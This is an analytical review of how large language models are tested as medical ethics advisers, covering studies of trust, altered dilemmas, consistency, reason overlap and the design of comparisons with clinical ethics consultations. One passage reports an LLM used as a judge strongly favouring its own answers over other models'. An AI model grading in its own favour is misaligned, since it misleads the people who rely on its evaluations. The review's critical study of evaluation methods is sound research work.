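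Myers and Everett (2025) studied moral advice rather than decisions in four experiments with a total of 2,604 people. Participants trusted machine advisers less than human ones. They also distrusted advisers, human or machine, who gave utilitarian advice, such as to sacrifice one person to save several, and they expected machines to be utilitarian. Even participants who agreed with a machine about a case expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human.

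These are two different kinds of distrust. A person who objects to an adviser for saying that Joan should die so that Helen can have better years has a moral objection to the advice. That objection may well be a good one, and it would be just as good if a health economist had said the same. Another person may agree with the advice but distrust it because a machine produced it. She may reasonably worry about the next case, since she has no track record to go on, but her distrust has no bearing on whether this answer was correct.

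Doctors' attitudes are similarly mixed. Benzinger and colleagues surveyed 200 anaesthesiologists and 200 internists in Germany, who read a description of an imaginary preference predictor. The doctors were hesitant about the program but did not reject it, and they viewed clinical ethics consultation more favourably. The comparison was uneven, because about 82% of them worked in a hospital that offered consultation, and 59% of those had used it, whereas they knew the program only from a short description.

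The doctors' reasons are more informative than their ratings. When the researchers asked about risks, 146 doctors mentioned dehumanisation, 55 mentioned colleagues relying on the program too much, and only 46 mentioned wrong predictions. When asked about benefits, 122 hoped for faster decisions and 88 for more objective ones. One doctor valued an ethics consultation because it makes the team and the relatives pause and ask whether what they are doing is good for the patient and what he wants. A program could be right every time and still not give them that pause. Most of this unease is therefore about how the decision is made, so a study that scores verdicts would not show whether it is justified.

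The German doctors and the participants in Bigman and Gray's medical studies judged machines they had only read about. The experiments that used real advice mostly covered everyday matters, such as infidelity and bad manners. These studies provide very little evidence about how people rate a real machine's advice on a real medical dilemma. Few of the people whose ratings would matter most, such as patients, relatives and nurses, have taken part.

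### What a rating measures

A rating of usefulness depends on whose use the rater has in mind. Meincke and colleagues told participants in the main study to imagine themselves as the reader who had sent in the question. This suits an advice column, but moral advice often matters most to somebody who didn't ask for it. A son who wants his mother's cancer kept from her might find it very useful to learn how to phrase that request to the doctor, but his mother would not, because she would like to settle her affairs.

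People also rate advice more highly when it is well written. Matching GPT-4's style to Appiah's removed one difference, but it could not make the two equally clear or tactful, and Meincke and colleagues accept that their participants judged substance and delivery together. LLMs write fluently about almost anything, so they have an advantage on any measure that includes fluency. This could be dangerous in a hospital, where someone reading a smooth paragraph about compassion may not notice that it never mentions the patient's refusal.

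A subtler problem is that a rater who is persuaded by a reply will rate it highly because he now agrees with it. This is how advice ought to work if the argument is sound, but a bad argument that persuades him will get the same high rating, and he won't be able to tell that it is bad.

Ratings are still some evidence about what is right. People can recognise a good reason, and if nearly everyone who reads a piece of advice is appalled by it, that is a reason to reconsider it, as in reflective equilibrium. A large group of raters might even be more reliable than any one of them, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. All this assumes that the raters know the relevant facts, think about the case, and don't share a mistake. Meincke and colleagues counted only answers that took at least 20 seconds, which is enough to exclude people who click at random but not much time to weigh two replies to a moral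 dilemma. Members of the public also can't be expected to know the law on capacity, so they may not notice when a kind and sensible reply recommends something illegal.

People's dislike of moral advice is also a poor guide to whether the advice is wrong. If a doctor asked what to do about the Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood, the right advice, on most views of consent, would be to let her refuse. Many readers would hate that advice. They would probably prefer advice to save her somehow, and might still prefer it after someone explained that it meant holding her down. A machine trained on such ratings would learn to give the comforting answer.

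Researchers could test how much ratings depend on substance by writing two replies about that patient, one that gives the correct advice in clumsy prose and one that is well written but doesn't mention her refusal, and then swapping the styles for half of the raters. If raters prefer the well-written reply whichever advice it contains, their ratings mostly measure prose. If they consistently prefer the correct advice, their ratings of a machine deserve more weight, at least in cases of that kind. Neither Aharoni and colleagues nor Meincke and colleagues included such a check, so we don't know how their participants would have rated well-written advice that was plainly wrong.

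## Testing the machine's reasons and consistency

A machine can give correct advice for a reason that would lead to wrong advice about the next patient. Suppose it advises doctors to honour two patients' refusals of a ventilator. The advice is right because both patients are competent and have clearly refused. But if the machine gave it because both were dying anyway, it will give the wrong advice about a third competent patient who refuses just as clearly but would recover with treatment. Researchers have therefore started to test what a machine's verdicts depend on. They change the facts of a case, surround them with extra detail, compare the machine's stated reasons, or ask the same question many times.

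### Moral performance and moral competence

In February 2026, Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap for such tests in *Nature*. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers for whatever reason, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, told his university's news site, "You can perform well but not understand" (UAB Reporter, 2026).

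Some people reserve "moral competence" for agents that have motives, bear responsibility and care about others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current LLMs lack moral competence in this sense. The roadmap's definition is easier to test because it concerns only what a machine's answers depend on.

A hospital can't check every case its machine will handle, so good performance on the cases it has checked isn't enough. The hospital also needs a reason to expect right verdicts in untested cases, and Haas and colleagues think that evidence of competence is likely to be the best reason available.

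The researchers see three main obstacles to getting that evidence. The first is the facsimile problem, which is that a model that seems to reason about a case may be reproducing text it has learned. Developers train LLMs on much of the internet, including the standard moral test cases and decades of commentary on them. The researchers therefore want new questions, designed to expose a model that merely produces the answers people want to hear. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother, a situation that few training texts have probably discussed.

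The second obstacle, moral multidimensionality, is that a moral judgment depends on many considerations at once. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. The researchers would vary both morally relevant and irrelevant details in each question and see which changes affect the answer. They would also vary the wording and format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

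The third obstacle is pluralism. According to UAB Reporter, moral norms vary between cultures and fields, so the researchers suggest a global effort to write tests for particular cultures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* uses the same term for a different problem, in which one model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints. The model might defend keeping a cancer diagnosis secret when the son asks and telling the truth when his mother asks. It is then unclear whose competence the test would measure.

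May doesn't believe that current models are morally competent, but a Cosmos Institute essay, *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, says they are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. It recommends testing this by asking a leading model about a favourite philosophical puzzle or a personal dilemma. The puzzle is weak evidence because the model has probably read about it, and the dilemma is better, though whoever describes it has usually already picked out the facts that matter.

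Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations of LLMs' ethics from 2020 to 2025 for *Beyond Verdicts* (2026). All but one scored verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference standard. Only 28 checked whether the model was consistent, and only 27 judged the quality of its reasoning. They argue that a model should be reasonable, as we expect one another to be. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can give adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes. This standard suits disputed cases because it doesn't require a single right answer, but someone still has to decide what range is acceptable.

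Researchers also disagree about what moral competence is. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* notes that existing tests use different definitions and so lead to different conclusions about the same technology. A report that a model "has moral competence" therefore means little unless it names the test the model passed.

### Changing the facts

Models fail most strikingly when a famous case is altered. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York, writing in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, started from the dilemma in which religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that their child needs to survive. The usual answer is that doctors should seek authority to override the parents. The researchers changed the case so that the parents had agreed to the transfusion, but some commercial models still recommended overriding the parents' refusal.

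The researchers got a similar result with an old riddle about a surgeon who says, "I can't operate on this boy, he's my son." In the original, the boy's father was in an accident with him, and the answer is that the surgeon is his mother. The researchers changed the riddle to state that the surgeon was the boy's father, and some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother.

In these cases the models' answers evidently depended on a resemblance to the well-known version, not on whether anyone had refused, which is an example of the facsimile problem. But the researchers chose famous cases, where a model is most likely to repeat a learned answer, so the failures don't show how often a model would misread an ordinary patient's chart. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Repeating the test with a newer model would be less informative, because the altered cases are now public and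 the model may have learned those too, so each new test needs new alterations.

The test also needs more than one kind of alteration. Of three hypothetical machines deciding whether to override the parents, one always recommends overriding, one changes its verdict whenever anything in the text changes, and one bases its verdict on whether the parents have consented.

| Change to the case | What the verdict should do | Always overrides | Reacts to any change | Goes by consent |
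|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree instead of refusing | Change | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| It happens on a Tuesday, not a Monday | Stay the same | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| The same facts in different words | Stay the same | Passes | Fails | Passes |

A researcher who made only irrelevant changes could not tell the first machine from the third. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes such a test, which checks whether the moral features a model picks out stay the same under changes that shouldn't matter. Researchers can use it without marking each answer as right or wrong, and without having one LLM grade another, which would assume that the grader is already competent. But a model that named harm and fairness in every case would pass, so the test is useful only alongside changes that should make a difference.

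Deciding which changes to a case are relevant is itself a moral judgment. The day of the week is clearly irrelevant, but people disagree about whether the number of a kidney patient's dependents should count. Anyone who marks a model down for responding to that number is taking a side in the disagreement.

### Burying the facts that matter

In hospitals, the morally important facts of a case are mixed in with routine details. A patient's refusal may be one line in a nurse's note. Nearly all the evaluations that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed used prepared cases in which somebody had already picked out the important facts. The 60 medical cases that Mitsuyama and colleagues wrote have a median length of 18 words, which is too short to test whether a machine would notice a refusal among routine details.

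In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested whether sorting the relevant facts from the irrelevant ones makes a difference. They asked people and six LLMs to assess 12 cases from published collections by listing the morally relevant features, weighting them, explaining why they mattered, reaching a conclusion, and naming any further information they would want. A second experiment used 12 new cases from an unpublished collection of everyday stories, with the loaded language removed and the relevant facts scattered among irrelevant ones. In each experiment, almost 600 people then compared pairs of answers without being told who had written them.

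The researchers summarised these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking competitors from the results of one-to-one contests. It gives each competitor a score β. If the lay people's answers have a score of 0, a model's chance of beating them is

> 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

For picking out the relevant features, the scores convert to these chances:

| Model | Published cases | New cases |
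|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |

Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal. It was one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although its answers still won 41 contests in 100. Four models beat lay people on the published cases. None did on the new ones, but only three did worse. Once they had listed the features, the models gave reasons and drew conclusions about as well as people did, and Gemini was better at saying what further information it needed. The models were weak mostly at noticing what mattered and judging how much it mattered.

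The two sets of cases differ in more than the amount of irrelevant detail. The published cases may have been in the models' training data, which would have raised the scores on them. A cleaner experiment would present each new case in both a short and a cluttered version. GPT-4o also helped rewrite the new cases, which may have made them easier for it. The human answers had an advantage too, because the researchers picked the best of several for each case but used each model's first answer.

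The scores are also ratings by members of the public, who may reward style. That makes it hard to tell why they rated professional philosophers, who also answered the new cases, no better than lay people at any of the five tasks. Perhaps philosophical training doesn't help with everyday dilemmas, or perhaps the raters couldn't recognise the help it gave.

None of the experiment's cases was medical, and developers have since replaced all six models. But the problem it points to would remain even if models scored better on short cases. If a doctor has to find the refusal in the notes and type it in before the machine can handle it properly, the doctor has made much of the ethical judgment, as the users of MedEthEx did when they decided whether a refusal was fully autonomous.

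### Comparing the reasons

A model can identify the right facts and reach the same verdict as people, yet give a different reason for it. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 500 short everyday cases. Three people judged each case and chose their reasons from a fixed list, and seven models did the same. The three leading models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) matched the majority verdict in 88% to 89% of cases. Four smaller models, two from Google's Gemma family and two Slovene models built on Gemma, matched it in 79% to 86%.

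When people or models judged an act wrong, they could choose several of ten principles, such as harm, honesty, keeping promises and respect. The researchers compared these choices using Jaccard overlap, which is the number of principles both chose divided by the number either chose. If one person picks harm and respect and another picks harm and honesty, they share one principle out of three, an overlap of 0.33. The averages for judgments of ordinary wrongdoing were:

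| Who was compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.42 |
| A person and a model | 0.35 |
| Two leading models | 0.69 |

The models' reasons differed from people's, but people's reasons differed from one another's almost as much. The comparison between people and models also includes the four smaller models, so it may understate how close the leading models' reasons were to people's. The leading models were strikingly similar to one another. If their shared way of seeing a case is mistaken, consulting a second model would rarely expose the mistake.

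There is a little evidence of the same thing in medicine. Mitsuyama and colleagues examined the reasons given in 14 cases where all five models gave the same answer. In two of the seven cases where every model answered no, the main justifications differed substantially. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but it shows that models may give the same answer and justify it differently.

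All these comparisons concern stated reasons, which may not be what produced the verdict, as Machidon and colleagues acknowledge. Snoswell and colleagues found that none of the 69 evaluations they examined had checked whether a model's verdicts depended on the reasons it gave. One way to check is to change the fact a reason relies on. If a model gives the patient's competence as its reason for honouring a refusal, the researcher can rewrite the case so that the patient is delirious and ask again. If the verdict stays the same and the model gives a new reason, the first verdict probably didn't depend on competence. It isn't proof, since a verdict can have two sufficient reasons, but a few such changes would usually show which facts affect the model's verdicts.

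### Steady models and divided people

Another test is to ask the same question repeatedly to see how firmly a model holds to an answer when people disagree. Dickerson and colleagues put 14 choices to each model 60 times. Each choice was between two kidney patients who differed in age, drinking or number of dependents, and lay participants in an earlier experiment had each made all 14 choices.

People chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of their responses. The models' figures were far lower:

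| Who chose | Responses for the less popular patient |
|---|---|
| Lay participants | 17.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2% |

Part of this gap comes from the method, because the human figure combines the answers of many people who disagree with one another, while each model's figure comes from asking one model the same questions repeatedly. A single surgeon who faced the same 14 choices 60 times would presumably vary less than a group of people would, though other research on kidney choices has found that individuals also hesitate and change their minds.

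The models generally preferred younger patients and lighter drinkers, as most people did. But Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependents, while most people favoured those with more. GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models also favoured patients with more dependents when nothing else differed, but disagreed with most people when age or drinking differed as well. A model can therefore match people's preferences on each factor separately and still combine the factors differently.

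Dickerson and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the models, which means training them further on a small set of examples, here people's choices. This brought the models' choices closer to the population's and made them express indecision more often, but it did not fully teach them to be undecided about the cases that divide people. A model that did learn this might only be imitating doubt, so the facsimile problem applies to uncertainty as well as to verdicts.

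The models in that study rarely chose a coin toss, but *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, by three of the same four researchers, found LLMs more willing to leave a decision to chance. The researchers described two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom had drunk heavily, used drugs, smoked or eaten badly. They gave the case to 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families, testing seven of them both with and without a mode that reasons at length before answering. The models and people rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour almost identically, averaging 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models mostly chose at random and said that deciding by past behaviour would be unfair.

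The two studies used different models, but the framing of the question probably affected the results too. The second study told the models that a patient was losing the kidney *because of* his habits, which makes fairness the obvious issue. The models' willingness to toss a coin seems to depend on whether the question draws attention to fairness, so it isn't a fixed trait.

The name "judgment-consequence gap" wrongly suggests that the models fail to follow through on their own judgment. A doctor can think a man is responsible for his drinking and also think it is not her job to punish him for it. The gap grew slightly when models reasoned at length, which makes it less likely to be a slip. The models also blamed patients much less than people did when the patients could not have known about the risk, and ignorance of that kind is usually a good excuse. Many ethicists would defend the models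 on both points, but a study that scored agreement with the public would mark them down.

Chandak and colleagues compared models with doctors instead of the public. They wrote 50 dilemmas with two medically reasonable options each, and doctors reviewed them. Twelve LLMs, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered each one ten times, at a setting that allows random variation. Twenty-five doctors answered once. The researchers measured how divided the answers were using entropy. If a share *p* of the answers favour one option, the entropy is

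> −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Entropy is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. The median was 0.855 for the doctors, equivalent to an 18 to 7 split, and 0 for 11 of the 12 models. The models' answers also did not vary more on the cases that divided doctors more, since the average correlation between model and doctor entropy was almost exactly zero.

The researchers then worked out which of the four principles each model and doctor favoured. For each option, they recorded whether it promoted a principle (+1), violated it (−1) or did neither (0), and subtracted one option's values from the other's. They looked for the four weights that best predicted the choices. For example, detaining a suicidal patient might score 2 points lower than discharging him on autonomy and 2 points higher on non-maleficence, with no difference on the other principles. A doctor with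 a weight of 0.5 for autonomy and 0.2 for non-maleficence would have a total of −1 + 0.4 = −0.6. Replacing β with this total in the formula for contests gives a 35% chance that she detains him.

The doctors as a group gave more weight to autonomy than to justice or non-maleficence. The models differed a good deal, but most fell within the range of the individual doctors. This suggests that most of the models are not extreme, though the range is wide and the weights depend on how the researchers labelled the options. When eight doctors relabelled them, pairs of doctors agreed only 59% of the time.

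Mitsuyama and colleagues' audit has no answer key by design and compares five models only with one another: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3-8B. Excluding one case that Claude refused to answer, pairs of models agreed 79% of the time on average, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.55.

Much of the disagreement came from Llama-3-8B. In 19 cases, a single model disagreed with the other four, and in 13 of those it was Llama-3-8B. Without it, the remaining four would have agreed between 86% and 88% of the time. The models agreed no more often on the cases that the researchers had labelled easy (75%) than on those labelled hard (80%), but only eight cases were labelled hard, so the difference could be chance.

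### Whether steadiness is a virtue

When a question has a clear answer, a model should give that answer every time, but how it should respond to an open question is less obvious.

Chandak and colleagues test the models partly against an ideal called distributional pluralism, which holds that a model's answers should split in the same proportions as people's. That makes sense for a program meant to simulate a survey, but it would be odd for an adviser. If doctors split 18 to 7 on a case, a model that copied the split would recommend the less popular option to 28% of identical patients, for reasons unrelated to them. Treating like cases alike is part of justice, and a patient could reasonably complain if running the model again would have changed the advice.

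However, consistency has a drawback when one model advises everybody. In the kidney study's mix of choices, people would give about 173 of every 1,000 kidneys to the less popular patient, while Llama 3.3 would give 2. If neither patient has a stronger claim, Llama makes no mistake in any single case. Yet older patients and heavier drinkers would almost never get a kidney, even though nobody had decided that they shouldn't. Human disagreement gives these patients a chance, but the result then depends on which surgeon is on duty. A deliberate lottery would spread the chances more fairly than either the model or the surgeons.

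A model could also give the same verdict every time while acknowledging how open the question is. Repeated answers don't show whether it does, because someone who thinks a choice is very close may still come down on the same side every time. A steady answer therefore isn't necessarily overconfident. Chandak and colleagues found that the models often acknowledged values on both sides, which is more than their verdicts alone would suggest. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports less favourable results for models on everyday dilemmas. The models it tested matched people's judgments when people agreed with each other, but relied on a narrower set of values than people did when people were divided.

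A more useful test would be to ask a model what share of doctors would choose each option and compare its estimate with a real panel's choices. Accurate estimates could show patients when doctors are divided, and patients' own priorities could then settle many of the choices. Mitsuyama and colleagues did collect confidence ratings from the models they tested. The median ranged from 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.95 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but without an answer key or a panel of doctors, we can't tell which model's confidence was more accurate.

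### The reply that people fail these tests too

Defenders of the machine can fairly say that doctors would do badly on many of these tests. *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians* had 12 doctors answer samples of 1,248 difficult questions. Two doctors agreed 55.9% of the time, a doctor and an LLM 57.9%, and two LLMs 76.8%. The study suggests that LLMs could be useful consultants in ambiguous cases. That doesn't follow from the agreement rates, because models trained on similar text can agree on a mistake, and the three models had also written the questions. But the rates do show that a doctor seeking a second opinion would have been no more likely to get a different answer from an LLM than from a colleague.

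People also sometimes give reasons that are not the real grounds for their verdicts. Around 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues told people about a brother and sister who slept together once, using contraception, and came to no harm. Many condemned it, citing the risk of a disabled child or emotional damage. When the interviewer pointed out that the story excluded both, they often dropped the reason but kept the verdict. This closely resembles a model overriding a refusal that nobody made. Chandak and colleagues also cite research in which doctors' decisions departed from their stated priorities.

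The reply is good if the claim is that the machine does better than people, since the machine then only has to fail less often than they do. It also counts against tests without human results for comparison. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) argues that LLM agents lack the prerequisites for coherent values. It measures competence by structural conditions instead of a human baseline, and many doctors might not meet those conditions.

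But a doctor and a model with similar failure rates would not be equally safe to rely on. A doctor who handles five hard cases well gives us some reason to trust her with a sixth, because people's failures are familiar and hospitals know roughly when to expect them, such as at the end of a long shift. A model may discuss a feeding tube with great subtlety and then miss that the parents have said yes, an error few people would think to check for. Snoswell and colleagues want mistakes to be understandable as well as rare, so that other people can predict them and take precautions.

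Machines are easier to test than doctors in one respect. Researchers can give a machine a thousand versions of the same case overnight, changing one fact at a time, to find where its answers go wrong. No doctor would sit through that, and one who did would remember her earlier answers. The newest models named in these studies, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, came out in late 2025. They took the tests of steadiness and agreement, but not the tests using the altered consent case or the buried facts. Good results on the last two tests, with new cases that doctors also answered, would be better evidence of competence than another high score on familiar vignettes.

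## Running a comparison that could support the claim

The most direct way to test an LLM against a clinical ethics service is to have both advise on the same real patients and have judges score the advice without knowing its source. Nobody seems to have published a blinded comparison like this in 2025 or 2026, or a prospective one, which would follow cases as they arise.

The closest attempts at such a comparison use written tests. In *Meet your new medical ethicist*, Sokol (2025) describes giving ChatGPT a 22-scenario honesty test for clinicians, with an answer key set by six professors. It scored 43 out of 44, above the average for third-year medical students and for medico-legal advisers. Sokol concludes that ChatGPT is now a credible ethics adviser, though he still recommends a human second opinion on important matters. The score is impressive, but ChatGPT lost only one mark, so the test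 can't show how it would do on harder cases. Written scenarios also make it clear that there is an ethical problem to find, so the test doesn't measure whether ChatGPT would notice one unprompted.

### Taking the cases as they come

A better study would start with consecutive cases, meaning every case of the relevant kind that arises between two dates set in advance. Researchers who pick their own cases tend to pick memorable ones with a clear issue. A mix of cases that looks nothing like the hospital's own log suggests this kind of selection. If researchers use textbook cases, the model may repeat an answer from its training data, as some models did in the Mount Sinai tests. Worse results on cases written after the model's training ended suggest this problem.

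The choice of records depends on which humans the machine is compared with. A log of ethics consultations contains only the problems that somebody noticed. If a doctor ventilated a patient without realising that the patient had refused, nobody would have called an ethics consultant. A comparison with doctors must therefore include every refusal of treatment on the ward, even those that nobody thought were difficult.

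### How many cases it takes

Suppose a machine makes no grave error in 60 cases. Its true rate of grave errors could still be as high as about 5%, or one patient in 20. At a rate of 4.9%, it would have a 5% chance of making none in 60 cases, because 0.951 to the power of 60 is about 0.05. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this upper limit, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 cases without a grave error. Doctors who make a grave error in 1% of cases would also have a 55% chance of making none in 60.

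Showing that the machine is *better* takes many more cases. If the humans' error rate is *p*₁ and the machine's is *p*₂, the number of decisions needed on each side is roughly

> *n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

| Difference to detect | Decisions on each side |
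|---|---|
| All errors, 15% against 7.5% | 275 |
| Grave errors in a high-risk group, 10% against 5% | 430 |
| Grave errors, 1% against 0.5% | 4,700 |

Even with 4,700 decisions each, the humans would make only about 47 grave errors and the machine about 23. Having both decide the same cases doesn't much reduce the number of cases needed if their errors are unrelated. If the machine made grave errors only in cases that the humans also got gravely wrong, about 1,600 cases would be enough, but nobody can count on that in advance.

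Published studies are too small to show that a machine makes grave errors less often than a competent doctor. The Mayo Clinic team used 44 cases, Mitsuyama and colleagues used 60, and METHAD's designers had 69 for training and testing together. Studies of this size can still reveal that a machine often goes badly wrong.

One hospital could not supply enough consultations. *Specific Trends in Pediatric Ethical Decision-Making* covers all 74 ethics consultations at Akron Children's Hospital from January 2001 to July 2019. At that rate, collecting 4,700 would take more than a thousand years. A national system could supply enough, since the US Veterans Health Administration's database holds records of more than 18,000 consultations, according to Relias Media's *VHA Uses Comprehensive Approach to Ethics Evaluation*. It would be easier to narrow the claim to cases where grave errors are common,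 such as refusals by patients whose capacity is in doubt, and to study every such case in several hospitals.

### Giving both sides the same information

An ethics consultant rarely works from a summary alone. She may talk to the nurse, track down an estranged brother, and learn that the patient refused surgery because he thought it would cost his family their house. If researchers give the machine her final report with the recommendation removed, it gets the decisive fact without having to find it. If they give it only the initial consultation request, she has an advantage from her inquiries rather than her judgment.

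The comparison is best run in two versions. In one, the consultant and the machine get the same file, frozen at the moment somebody asked for help, which compares their judgment. In the other, the consultant works as usual and the machine gets whatever it would get in practice, perhaps including answers to questions it asks the staff. If the machine does better in the first version and worse in the second, the consultants' strength is in finding things out. Readers of a study that ran only one version can still check where the decisive fact in each case came from, because a machine that does well only when a consultant has already found that fact has not replaced the consultant.

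### Settling the right answers first

Before anyone sees an answer, the researchers should write down which reference standard applies to which cases, which verdicts are acceptable, what counts as a grave error and which result matters most. Otherwise, they could determine the result by choosing a standard after reading the answers. In the University of Miami's comparison of five chatbots with the bioethicist Kenneth Goodman, one question was about withdrawing care from a patient with no capacity and no surrogate. The chatbots' suggestions included deferring to the ethics committee or the doctors, the university reports, while Goodman said that only a surrogate could decide. Those suggestions are wrong if his answer is the standard, but some of them might be right under a standard that allows a committee to decide when nobody can find a surrogate.

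The people who write the answer key should not be among those being tested. *Testing AI in real-world medical ethics* (Sokol, 2026) used a panel of four doctors who were also professors of medical ethics for a newer test, which covered professional boundaries. A similar panel could write the key for a study of ethics consultants, as long as none of its members were being tested.

Researchers who measure many things and pick their favourite afterwards will often find a difference that isn't there. With five unrelated measures, each tested at the 5% level, at least one will look significant by luck 23% of the time. The usual protection is a dated public protocol, and a main result that doesn't appear in it is a warning sign. Mitsuyama and colleagues set their prompt beforehand and did not adjust it to the results, but they wrote no formal protocol and did not register the study. This does little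 harm because they declared no winner, but it would be a serious weakness if they had.

### Hiding the source

Judges who know that a machine wrote the advice may rate it lower or higher for that reason. Removing the name isn't enough if the style reveals the source, so Meincke and colleagues showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to help it match his style. A stricter method is to have an editor rewrite both pieces of advice under the same headings and at the same length, and have a second person check that no points were added or lost. The researchers should then ask the judges to guess the source. If they are right much more than half the time, the editing hasn't hidden the source. If the machine's advice then scores higher only among judges who guessed correctly, their opinion of machines may explain the result.

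Using LLMs as judges could save money, but they may not rank AI models as specialists do. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) tested LLM judges on clinical questions, most of which were presumably not about ethics. Specialists and three LLMs compared the same blinded, randomly ordered answers. The LLMs generally agreed with the specialists about which AI model was best but not about the rest of the ranking. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other, averaged −0.2 between GPT-5.5's ratings and the specialists'. It was 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Combining LLMs into a jury did not help, giving a tau of −0.07.

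*PrinciplismQA* (2025), a test of LLMs on medical ethics, gives a more favorable assessment of automated marking. Three clinical experts and an automated pipeline graded 480 answers. The experts' agreement with one another, measured by the intraclass correlation (1 means perfect agreement), was 0.67, and the pipeline's agreement with their average was 0.71. The paper concludes that the pipeline slightly surpasses human agreement. But the average of three experts' grades is less noisy than one expert's grades, so it is easier to agree with. If 0.67 is the figure for single experts, a fourth expert of the same quality should agree with the average of the other three at about 0.75. The pipeline therefore looks slightly worse than another expert, which may still be good enough for sorting answers but not for deciding a close comparison.

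### Scoring verdict, reasons and process separately

An overall score can hide a weakness. In *Exploring the potential utility of AI large language models for medical ethics*, an expert panel gave GPT-4 4.7 out of 5 for technical clarity and 4.4 for non-technical clarity, but only 3.8 for both depth and acceptability. The average is 4.2, but two of the four scores measure how clearly GPT-4 wrote. The experts agreed only modestly with one another (intraclass correlation 0.54).

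A study should report separately whether the verdict was acceptable, whether the reasons supported it, and whether the process was good, including whether anyone spoke to the patient and whether the advice arrived in time. Some hospitals already collect part of this information. *Was the Consult Effective?* (Kusterbeck, 2024) reports that Northwell Health in New York surveys everyone who requests a consultation about its timeliness, its helpfulness in resolving the issue, their satisfaction, and whether they would use the service again. Those questions would work equally well for a machine, but they leave out the patient, who may have hated advice that the doctor found helpful.

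### The Ethics Consultation Quality Assessment Tool

Hospitals have struggled to judge human ethics consultations too. *Evaluating the effectiveness of clinical ethics committees*, a review of 29 articles, includes studies that read the minutes of committee meetings, interviewed members or surveyed the people who had asked for help. The most useful instrument for comparing humans with a machine is probably the Ethics Consultation Quality Assessment Tool (ECQAT), which the US Veterans Health Administration's ethics centre developed. Raters read the written record of a consultation and judge four elements, which Pearlman, Foglia and colleagues, in *Ethics Consultation Quality Assessment Tool*, list as:

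- the ethics question
- the information specific to the consultation
- the ethical analysis
- the conclusions or recommendations

They then give the whole record one score, from 1 (poor) to 4 (strong). Scores of 3 and 4 are acceptable.

Raters often disagree about the score. In *Finding the Right Tools for Assessing Quality of Clinical Ethics Consultation*, Magnus reports 43% agreement on the four-point scale and 74% on whether a record passes. If every level were equally common, chance would produce 25% and 50% agreement, so the kappas would be about 0.24 and 0.48. Training helps, but not enough. In *Training to Increase Rater Reliability When Assessing the Quality of Ethics Consultation*, Pearlman, Alfandre and colleagues (2018) gave 28 ethics consultants a six-session course. With practice, their scores moved closer to the experts' for records of every quality, but only a minority matched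 the experts at least 80% of the time. They were more accurate on very good and very bad records than on those in between.

Disagreement between raters makes a real difference harder to detect. If two raters agree on 74% of pass-or-fail judgments and make independent mistakes, each is right about 85% of the time. Suppose 90% of the machine's records and 70% of the consultants' truly deserve to pass. One such rater would pass about 78% of the machine's records and 64% of the consultants', shrinking the gap from 20 percentage points to 14. Detecting the smaller gap would take about 165 records on each side, compared with 60 for a perfect rater. Using several raters for each record would reduce this effect.

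Researchers have used the tool to score write-ups by ChatGPT. They gave it one, two or five old consultation notes as examples and asked it to write up a test case, first using whole notes and then using only their analysis and recommendations. Two raters gave the six write-ups overall scores between 1 and 3, and only one write-up reached the acceptable level. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT alone could not match human expertise. They may have been right, but six write-ups of one case are weak evidence, especially since raters using the tool so often disagree.

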